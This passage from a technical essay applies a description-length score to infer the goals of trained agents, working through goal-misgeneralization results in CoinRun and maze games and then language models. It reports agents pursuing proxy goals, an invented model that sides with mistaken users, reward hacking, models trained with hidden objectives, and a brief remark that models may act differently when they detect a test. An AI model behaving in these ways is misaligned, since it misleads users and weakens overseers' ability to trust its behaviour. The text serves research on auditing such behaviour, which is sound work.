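The result depends on the list of devices as much as on the list of goals. A table that depends only on the last move and the cell ahead can't describe a long detour, so goals look better on winding routes. If a device could be any program, it could contain a planner and a goal. The description using a goal could then be shorter than the one using a device by at most the length of that planner's program, by the same reasoning as in the invariance theorem. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises a device's computing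 time, along with the extra penalty on goals (λ = 2) mentioned earlier.

For the full CoinRun game, a reasonable list of devices would include rules such as "run right, and jump when something is in the way". This rule needs no planning and might predict much of a successful run, so avoiding enemies and obstacles is weak evidence that the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end.

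## Trained game-playing agents under distribution shift

Trained networks are a harder test for the score than scripted routes, because nobody knows the right label in advance. No published study appears to have computed a full two-part score for a trained game-playing network. Langosco and colleagues calculated code lengths only for scripted routes. They also reported what happened when their trained agents played modified levels, and some of these results are detailed enough to convert into bits.

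They trained most of their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The networks have no memory and see one frame at a time, so their action probabilities depend only on the current picture. These are the main tests:

| Game | Training | Test | Rivals separated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin at a random spot | coin or right-hand end | agent generally ignored the coin |
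| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | passable end wall | move right or go to the wall | passed through in 114 of 114 cases |
| Maze | cheese in the top-right corner | cheese anywhere | cheese or corner | agent went to the corner |
| Maze | yellow diagonal line | yellow gem and red diagonal line | colour or shape | chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | open chests or collect keys | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

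The wall test is the easiest to score. As calculated earlier, it favours "move right" by 115 bits if the error rate is below one half.

### Colour, shape and spare keys

The same scoring works for the colour test. If we treat each of the 102 cases as one choice, 89 per cent means that the agent chose the yellow gem 91 times. With the error rate again below one half, "go to the yellow object" leaves a residual of 53 bits and "go to the diagonal line" leaves 108. A plain list takes 102 bits, so the diagonal-line goal does not shorten the description. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, so some of the other 11 cases may not have been choices of the red line. Those cases would be errors under both goals.

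In training, the agent was rewarded for collecting a yellow diagonal line, and the test levels contain no such object, so the result doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test levels, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them.

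Whether fetching a spare key is an error under the goal "open chests" depends on the planner. Without discounting, the agent loses nothing by collecting spare keys first, provided it still has time to open every chest. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 2 per cent. Under an ε-greedy planner, the detour is a series of errors, while under a Boltzmann planner it is nearly as good as going straight to the chest. The paper doesn't report how many such detours the agent made, so we can't calculate a residual under either planner.

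Langosco and colleagues also saw the agent occasionally spend the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, at the top right of the screen. This is better evidence against "open chests", because the agent left chests unopened. It also counts against "collect keys", since the agent already had those keys. The hypothesis "go to anything that looks like a key" would predict this behavior.

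### The value network disagrees with the policy

The training method, PPO, uses one network with two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Because the critic assigns a number to every situation, it might seem like the place to look for the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was passable, the estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall but hadn't yet gone through it.

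An analyst who took the goal from the critic would therefore choose "go to the wall", which all 114 crossings contradict. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic learned different proxies. But the critic's high estimate need not reflect a preference. In training, reward always followed soon after the agent reached the wall, so the critic may just have learned to predict that reward. The score should use the actor's choices, because these are the agent's behaviour. An analyst could also score hypotheses about the critic, but would need a separate total because the data would be the critic's numerical estimates.

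### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the game *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but an agent running to the right sometimes touches a coin without aiming for it. The agent also ran past coins, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with a coin visible behind it.

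Suppose an analyst counts every collected coin as a success for "reach the coin" and an error for "move right". With error rates below one half, "reach the coin" would then lead by about 1,200 bits. This result is wrong because it treats "move right" as a prediction that the agent will miss the coin. "Move right" makes no such prediction without a base rate for accidental contact.

Armstrong and colleagues estimated that rate with a program that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected 55.50 per cent of the coins. The trained agent collected 3.63 percentage points more, a difference too large to be chance over so many levels. Describing the agent's 50,000 outcomes takes about 194 more bits with a code based on the program's rate than with one based on the agent's observed rate.

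Those 194 bits show that the program's rate is wrong for this agent, but not that it wants coins. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this agent collects more because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Even with the right base rate, outcomes are weak evidence of an agent's goal. In the same study, an agent given the coin as its goal collected 71.70 per cent of the coins using ACE, a proprietary method that the paper promotes. If a coin-seeking agent succeeds at that rate and one that ignores coins succeeds at 59.13 per cent, each level gives about 0.05 bits of evidence on average. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a single choice where the two goals call for different actions gives 3.8 bits, as much as the outcomes of about 73 levels. The analyst should therefore score actions or routes wherever the record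 includes them.

### Does the agent have a mixed goal?

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even after training with the coin always at the end of the level, their agent touched the coin more often than that. This could mean it has a mixed goal, such as "move right, but take a coin if it is close".

Evidence from other agents suggests the opposite. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks on CoinRun and tested them for 1,000 episodes with the coin visible and with it invisible. The average rewards were nearly identical, so the paper concludes that the agents hit the coin by chance. A difference of two or three percentage points in a single network would be hard to detect in 1,000 episodes, so a weak attraction to the coin is still possible. These networks also differed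 from Langosco and colleagues' agent in having a memory and in their training method, so they may have learned a different goal.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a CoinRun agent's internal features represent the coin. A second policy learned when the agent should hand control to an expert. When this policy received the game picture, it handed over control 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the agent's internal features from the penultimate layer, it did so 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, mainly near ledges in both cases.

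Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent is very unlikely to have a mixed goal involving the coin. But the second policy may have ignored some information about the coin, because it learned only what helped it earn reward, and asking near ledges worked well.

A mixed goal can make up for its extra length only if seeing the coin changes what the agent does. Suppose the coin lies one jump above the agent's path in 100 levels, and the agent jumps in 40 of them when the coin is visible and in 30 when it is invisible. Describing these choices with two jump rates takes about 1 bit more than with one shared rate, so these results don't justify the mixed goal's extra length. With 1,000 levels in each condition and the same percentages, two rates take about 12 bits less than one.

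If the network has no memory, the analyst can compare its responses directly by showing it the same frame with and without the coin. If removing the coin never changes the action probabilities, the coin doesn't influence the agent's behaviour. Until someone runs this test on Langosco and colleagues' agent, its surplus of coins is only weak evidence for a mixed goal.

### Small changes to the training levels

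Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in some of the levels. Randomizing it in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in about half of the randomized levels, it loses only about 1 per cent of its average reward when 2 per cent of levels are randomized. This small loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

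Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which is a lot of data for the score. If only a tenth of them contained a choice on which "reach the coin" and "move right" disagree, those 200 choices, at 3.8 bits each, would give 760 bits. The analyst could then tell the two goals apart using the training levels alone, as long as the training program had saved the agent's actions.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, spreading its positions evenly over part of the level in every training run. Varying the position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere in the level at test time. Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position much more in the maze. They placed it at random in a square region at the top right, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The amount of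 variation needed to remove a proxy therefore depends on the game.

How often a situation occurs in training may matter less if training focuses on the levels where the agent does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare ordinary training, which maximises average reward, with training that minimises the largest expected *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. A rare level in which the agent runs past the cheese has little effect on the average but produces high regret. They prove that, in an idealised limit, regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralization, which ordinary training doesn't always do.

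Results like these could also supply the prior suggested earlier, based on past training runs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents from more than 100 training procedures, some with several stages, and tests each in more than 250 shifted environments to try to predict behaviour in new environments from how an agent was trained.

### Goals between two extremes

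In one experiment, Shah and colleagues did find behaviour partway between what two candidate goals would produce. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid, earning a point for each apple and losing one when a monster hits it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. But they didn't always put shields first, so Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum.

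A reward function can express this by giving a shield a value between 0 and 1 when no monsters remain. Estimating that value from 10,000 choices would add about 7 bits to the goal's description, which a moderate improvement in fit would easily outweigh. The published curves don't show whether this reward function is right, because they average over eight networks. Some networks might always prefer shields while others behave as intended, so an analyst would need to score each network separately.

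Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it while losing points. "Follow the partner" predicts this behaviour. "Visit the spheres in the right order" predicts it only with a planner that always treats the partner's order as correct. The agent could observe its own losses, so a planner that learns from them would stop following the partner. With that planner, the right-order goal would fail to predict the behaviour, and "follow the partner" would have a much shorter description length.

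### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

The most detailed behavioural data come from the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. In test mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

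They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square, and the mouse has to leave the corner route to get the cheese. This makes accidental collection much less of a problem than in CoinRun.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. Mini and colleagues then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in a given maze. The measurements were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The predictions were correct for 82.4 per cent of the mazes held back from fitting.

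Accuracy isn't a code length, and the paper doesn't report the regression's probabilities for individual mazes. But we can build a simple code by using its yes-or-no predictions and then marking the errors. If we treat every failure to reach the cheese as a choice of the corner, the results are roughly as follows:

| Hypothesis | Correct predictions | Residual cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| go to the corner | 28.6% | 5,250 |
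| go to the cheese | 71.4% | 4,530 |
| cheese or corner, depending on three distances | 82.4% | 3,520 |

A plain list takes 5,239 bits, so "go to the corner" explains nothing by itself. "Go to the cheese" does much better, although this network is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The conditional hypothesis saves about another 1,000 bits. Stating it takes about 25 bits for its four fitted numbers, 7 bits to pick three of the 11 measurements that Mini and colleagues tried, and some more to define the distances. Even if those definitions took several hundred bits, the conditional hypothesis would still give the shortest total description.

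This is good evidence that the mouse's choices depend on the maze, but it doesn't establish that the mouse switches between two goals. An agent with one fixed goal might value both the cheese and the corner and discount delayed rewards. Such an agent would also choose the cheese more often when the cheese is nearby.

Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, points out that discounting depends only on the number of steps, so straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a discounting agent. The evidence that it does matter is mixed. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, but made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, so that effect is much better supported.

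The measurements are also correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In hand-edited mazes, lengthening the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance reliably made the mouse less likely to head for it. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was more steps away, and when it was farther from the corner. The result for straight-line distance to the cheese was less consistent.

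Another possible explanation is that the network fails to detect cheese in unfamiliar places. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the middle of the network that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement values came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. The network therefore detects cheese outside the training region, so its choice of the corner isn't just a failure to detect the cheese. It could still detect distant cheese less reliably.

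Grietzer proposes one simple goal that might account for the main effects. Under this hypothesis, the mouse gets value on every turn for being near the top-right corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. He is somewhat sceptical that this would predict the mouse's choices well but thinks it deserves a fair trial, which a two-part score would provide.

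### Data for a full score

To score a trained network properly, an analyst would need a record of every situation and action, with the boundaries between episodes marked. Most published results give only the percentage of episodes with a given outcome, which leaves out the intermediate choices. The analyst would also need levels where the rival goals agree and a hypothesis language fixed in advance.

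It would help to save the network's action probabilities π(a|s) as well. The analyst could then calculate the expected residual for each situation,

−Σₐ π(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s,H)

instead of relying on the one action the network happened to sample. Suppose the network goes toward the cheese with probability 0.75 at a decision square. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the expected evidence for "go to the cheese" over "go to the corner" is 2.1 bits. A single sampled action would give 4.2 bits for one goal or the other.

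In CoinRun, the difficult part is working out the best actions, because the agent has to time jumps and avoid moving enemies. Langosco and colleagues mention predicting the behaviour for each candidate goal from agents trained on that reward, but say the exact calculation is intractable. An analyst could approximate it by training a few reference networks per goal and averaging their action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues have already trained one such network, their expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. Using reference networks would make their mistakes and habits part of the planner, so the analyst should check that they predict the tested agent well on ordinary levels.

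The shortest description of a large network as a device, meaning a mapping from pictures to actions, is unknown. Decision trees are easier to measure, since they choose actions through a series of readable tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains such policies and includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. The agent has to avoid lava and reach a target that is always in the top-right corner during training, but the test levels change the positions of both. A tree with 7 yes-or-no tests on 64 possible inputs and 8 outcomes, each naming one of 4 actions, takes about 73 bits to write down. An analyst could compare that directly with the length of a description that states a goal and its exceptions.

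The maze is probably the best place to start. Mini and colleagues have released their code and data, and the best move for either goal is easy to find because there is only one direct route. A first test could compare Grietzer's simple goal with the rule based on three distances, which sets a target of roughly 3,550 bits plus the bits needed to define the distances.

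## Language models as the scored agent

When the agent is a language model, each situation is a prompt and each action is the model's reply. An analyst can write a goal in plain English, such as "give correct answers", and use another language model to work out what the goal predicts. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) adapts the two-part score to descriptions of a model's behaviour, multiplying the average residual code length per prompt by an adjustable weight. Setting that weight to the number of prompts in the record gives the ordinary score. No published study appears to have computed a complete score for a language model's goal, but several have built parts of one.

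### The length of an English sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities, including that of an end marker, gives the probability of a whole sentence. The description length of the hypothesis, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability. The same *reference model* scores every goal, so its size doesn't affect the comparison.

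*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used description lengths from a language model to predict how people generalise. Eight people saw a few example numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated whether other numbers belonged with them. One model proposed English rules such as "powers of two", and a small open model, CodeGen 350M, supplied each rule's prior probability, which determines its description length. The predictions fitted the ratings fairly well. Tuning the prior to human judgments made the fit much better, and writing the rules in Python instead of English made it worse. English may therefore be a good language for describing concepts that people find natural, but not necessarily for describing the goals of trained models.

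The calculation needs token probabilities, which companies don't always provide for their models. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, compare English hypotheses by how well a language model predicts labels when it follows each one, with a fixed error rate of 5 per cent. They can sample hypotheses from a model but can't calculate their probabilities, so their comparison leaves out each hypothesis's description length. An analyst could calculate that length with a small open model, as Ellis did, and still use a larger model to predict behaviour.

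### A language model as the planner

To use a language model as the planner, the analyst instructs it to pursue the candidate goal, gives it the prompt that the tested model received, and records the probability it assigns to the tested model's answer. Summing −log₂ of these probabilities gives the number of bits needed to encode the answers given that goal, called the log loss in machine learning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a similar step, making a separate language model call to get the likelihood of each action under each hypothesis about an agent's preferences.

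The record should consist of choices between fixed answers, because a 200-word reply can take hundreds of bits to encode, mostly for wording that has little to do with the goal. If a planner told to please the user also wrote more cheerfully, its style could determine which hypothesis scores better.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a two-part score for choices between two texts. Its method generates English principles, such as "select the more polite output", and keeps those that help a language model reproduce a set of recorded preferences. The paper describes this as compression, but the method limits the number of principles instead of counting bits.

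Counting bits would change the interpretation of one of their results. They reversed the human preferences in a dataset and tested the principles on 324 new pairs. A model following the principles agreed with 61 per cent of the reversed preferences, compared with 34 per cent for a model with no principles. Under the error code from the worked example, 61 per cent agreement saves about 8 bits over a plain list of the preferences, which is probably fewer than it takes to write even one principle in English. Reversing the choices of the model without principles saves about 21 bits, so "Choose the worse answer" might have been a better explanation than the whole list of principles.

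### Correct answers or agreeable ones

In this invented example, a language model answers 140 questions with two possible answers each, and every prompt includes the user's opinion. The user is right in 100 prompts, and the model answers 95 of them correctly. The user is wrong in the other 40, and the model gives the user's answer in 30 of those.

The reference model prices "give correct answers" at 14 bits and "give answers the user agrees with" at 22. When the user is right, the planner gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 under either goal. When the user is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if told to be correct, and the user's answer a probability of 0.8 if told to be agreeable. These are the costs in bits:

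| | Give correct answers | Give answers the user agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis cost | 14 | 22 |
| Residual, 100 prompts where the user is right | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Residual, 40 prompts where the user is wrong | 101.2 | 32.9 |
| Total | 143.8 | 83.5 |

The hypothesis "give answers the user agrees with" yields a total description 60.3 bits shorter than its rival, "give correct answers", which needs more bits than a plain list of the 140 answers. On the 100 prompts where the user is right, taken alone, "give correct answers" would have led by 8 bits because the sentence stating that goal is shorter.

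A model whose goal is to answer correctly might still defer to the user on a hard question, so the analyst should choose questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates capability from goal-directedness, which it defines as a model's tendency to use its capabilities toward a goal. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Its measure takes the goal as given, so it can't show which of two goals explains a model's behaviour.

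### Habits of the reference model

Suppose the planner tends to flatter users. When told to give correct answers, it still assigns a probability of 0.6 to a mistaken user's answer. The residual for those 40 prompts falls from 101.2 bits to 35.3, and the total for "give correct answers" falls to 78.0. This goal now beats its rival by 5.5 bits, although the tested model's answers haven't changed. With this planner, flattery is scored as a normal way of trying to be correct. The same could easily happen if the analyst used the tested model, or a closely related one, as the planner.

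A planner may also fail to follow a goal that conflicts with its training. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo principles for the reversed preferences, it did no better than chance, while GPT-4o followed the same principles with some success. With a planner like GPT-3.5-Turbo, the residual for an unusual goal would take many bits to encode even if the goal described the tested model perfectly.

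The reference model's biases also affect the code length of each hypothesis. A model trained on many instructions to be accurate and helpful will probably assign short codes to goals like accuracy and helpfulness. If the same model also predicts the agent's behavior under each hypothesis, its bias toward ordinary goals counts twice. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several models from different developers, but models trained on similar text may share biases.

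In this example, the analyst doesn't need a language model as the planner, because the correct answer and the user's opinion are known for every prompt. Comparing each goal's predictions directly with the agent's 140 choices gives 35 errors for "give correct answers" and 15 for "give answers the user agrees with". With the averaged error code, the totals are 131.0 and 94.7 bits, so the second goal leads by 36.3 bits, and this lead doesn't depend on any planner's habits. A model is needed only when an analyst can't work out a goal's predictions by rule, as with "be kind".

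### Rewards inferred from a model's outputs

Most attempts to infer a language model's objective describe it with numerical weights instead of a sentence. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to produce less toxic text. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit rewards that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained models above toxic outputs from the original ones. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy.

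Because the outputs were paired by toxicity, a reward fitted to them would probably separate toxic from non-toxic text even if the trained model were pursuing something else. The method also has no term for the length of the reward's description, and its margin-based loss doesn't assign probabilities to the model's choices.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replaced the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. The method compares a completion o⁺ from the trained model with a completion o⁻ from the original model for the same prompt. It assumes that the probability of preferring o⁺ is a logistic function of R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), where R is a weighted sum of features from inside a language model. It chooses a distribution q over the weights θ to maximise

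E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. With the sign reversed, these terms look much like a residual cost plus a hypothesis cost. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) traces the connection to a 1993 result by Hinton and van Camp, that such a sum is an upper bound on description length. It also cites a finding by Blier and Ollivier that the bound is often loose, and that predicting each item from the ones before it gives much shorter codes.

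In Bou and colleagues' method, however, the residual is the number of bits needed to state which of two texts came from the trained model, not the number needed to encode that model's choices. On the toxicity task, the inferred reward identified the right text in 75 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. At 75 per cent, marking the errors takes about 0.81 bits per pair, so the reward saves only about 0.19 bits per pair.

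Bou and colleagues also trained the original model on the inferred reward. A reward fitted over one round of data led to broken replies such as "Edit. And", which were non-toxic because they had almost no content. Rewards fitted over two to five rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

Two papers try to make such rewards easier to interpret. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a separate reward network from a trained model and searches it for features linked to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) produce weighted objectives written in English. Their method examines replies from successive stages of training, proposes an objective that might explain the part of the reward not yet accounted for, and repeats the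 process. The user sets the maximum number of objectives.

Chen and colleagues report that models trained on the discovered objectives earned over 90 per cent as much true reward as models trained directly on that reward. This ratio doesn't subtract what the model would have earned without training, so it may overstate the fit. In a case study with a reward meant to encourage helpfulness, the method found an undesirable objective, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts, in 20 of 34 trials. Asking a model directly for objectives never found an undesirable one.

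This method would be a good source of candidate goals, but it fits the objectives to the training reward rather than to the model's choices. In the coin game, it would return "reach the coin" because the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. The analyst would still have to score those candidates on prompts where they predict different choices.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, do use a model's own choices. They asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a utility distribution to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

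Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

The formula gives every choice a probability, so we could use it to compute how many bits it takes to encode the choices given the utilities. The utilities themselves would take many bits to describe, because 500 outcomes need 500 means and 500 variances, leaving 998 free parameters once the scale is fixed. Assuming n = 20,000 comparisons, the usual ½ log₂ n bits per parameter comes to about 7,100 bits. To offset this, the utilities would have to shorten the encoding of the choices by about 0.36 bits per comparison. A short goal stated in English could easily have a lower total, even if it predicted the choices slightly less well.

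Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the answers. This removes any preference for one position from the results, but that preference is part of the model's behaviour. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all outcomes, while the rule "answer A" would predict every reply. The score should therefore encode the individual replies, and the hypotheses compared should include such rules as devices.

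*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the maximum causal entropy planner, and its experiments used small simulated worlds. It lets the analyst define utility over variables other than the system's actions, so it can exclude the greedy pair's reward. When a language model answers a question, the answer is both the action and the main outcome, so the analyst would have to define utility over something else, such as whether the user agrees.

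### Different goals under different prompts

A language model's prompt often contains a goal. Since the inputs add the same number of bits under every hypothesis, "follow the prompt" is a short description that could cover a huge range of tasks. A lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, takes extra bits to describe. It can offset them only by better predicting what the model does when it departs from its instructions or when the instructions leave a choice.

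The model may also pursue different goals for different users. In the invented example, suppose that in 30 of the 40 prompts with a mistaken user, the user claims to be an expert. The model agrees with the user in 29 of these prompts, but in only 1 of the other 10. The hypothesis "agree with users who claim expertise, otherwise give correct answers" then encodes the model's answers in 16.5 fewer bits than simple agreement does. If stating this hypothesis takes 35 more bits, its total description length becomes lower only after about 85 prompts with a mistaken user, in the same proportions.

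Two papers give mixed evidence about how stable models are across prompts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its probability estimates and uses those beliefs to predict its decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. More capable models also needed less setting-specific information, which suggests that one description can cover more of their behaviour. By contrast, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that its agent responded to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. An analyst should therefore report the score separately for each kind of prompt, as with the game levels.

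A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a score from test prompts may not apply to ordinary use.

### Models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers could check the score on models trained to have a known objective. According to Chen and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it with prompts and tools for inspecting the network. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours, so an analyst has to infer them from other evidence.

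One of the 14 behaviours is sycophantic deference, which closely matches "give answers the user agrees with". An analyst who didn't know the labels could use the same prompts to score this goal and "give correct answers" on all 56 models. If the method works, the scores should distinguish the deferential models from the rest. The comparison should include models trained in different ways, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that training on demonstrations made a behaviour harder to uncover than training on synthetic documents did.

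The labels record what the developers tried to teach, but a model trained to defer may have learned something narrower, such as deferring only to confident users. If the score did not match a label, the analyst would need to test the model on new prompts with confident and hesitant users to tell which was wrong.
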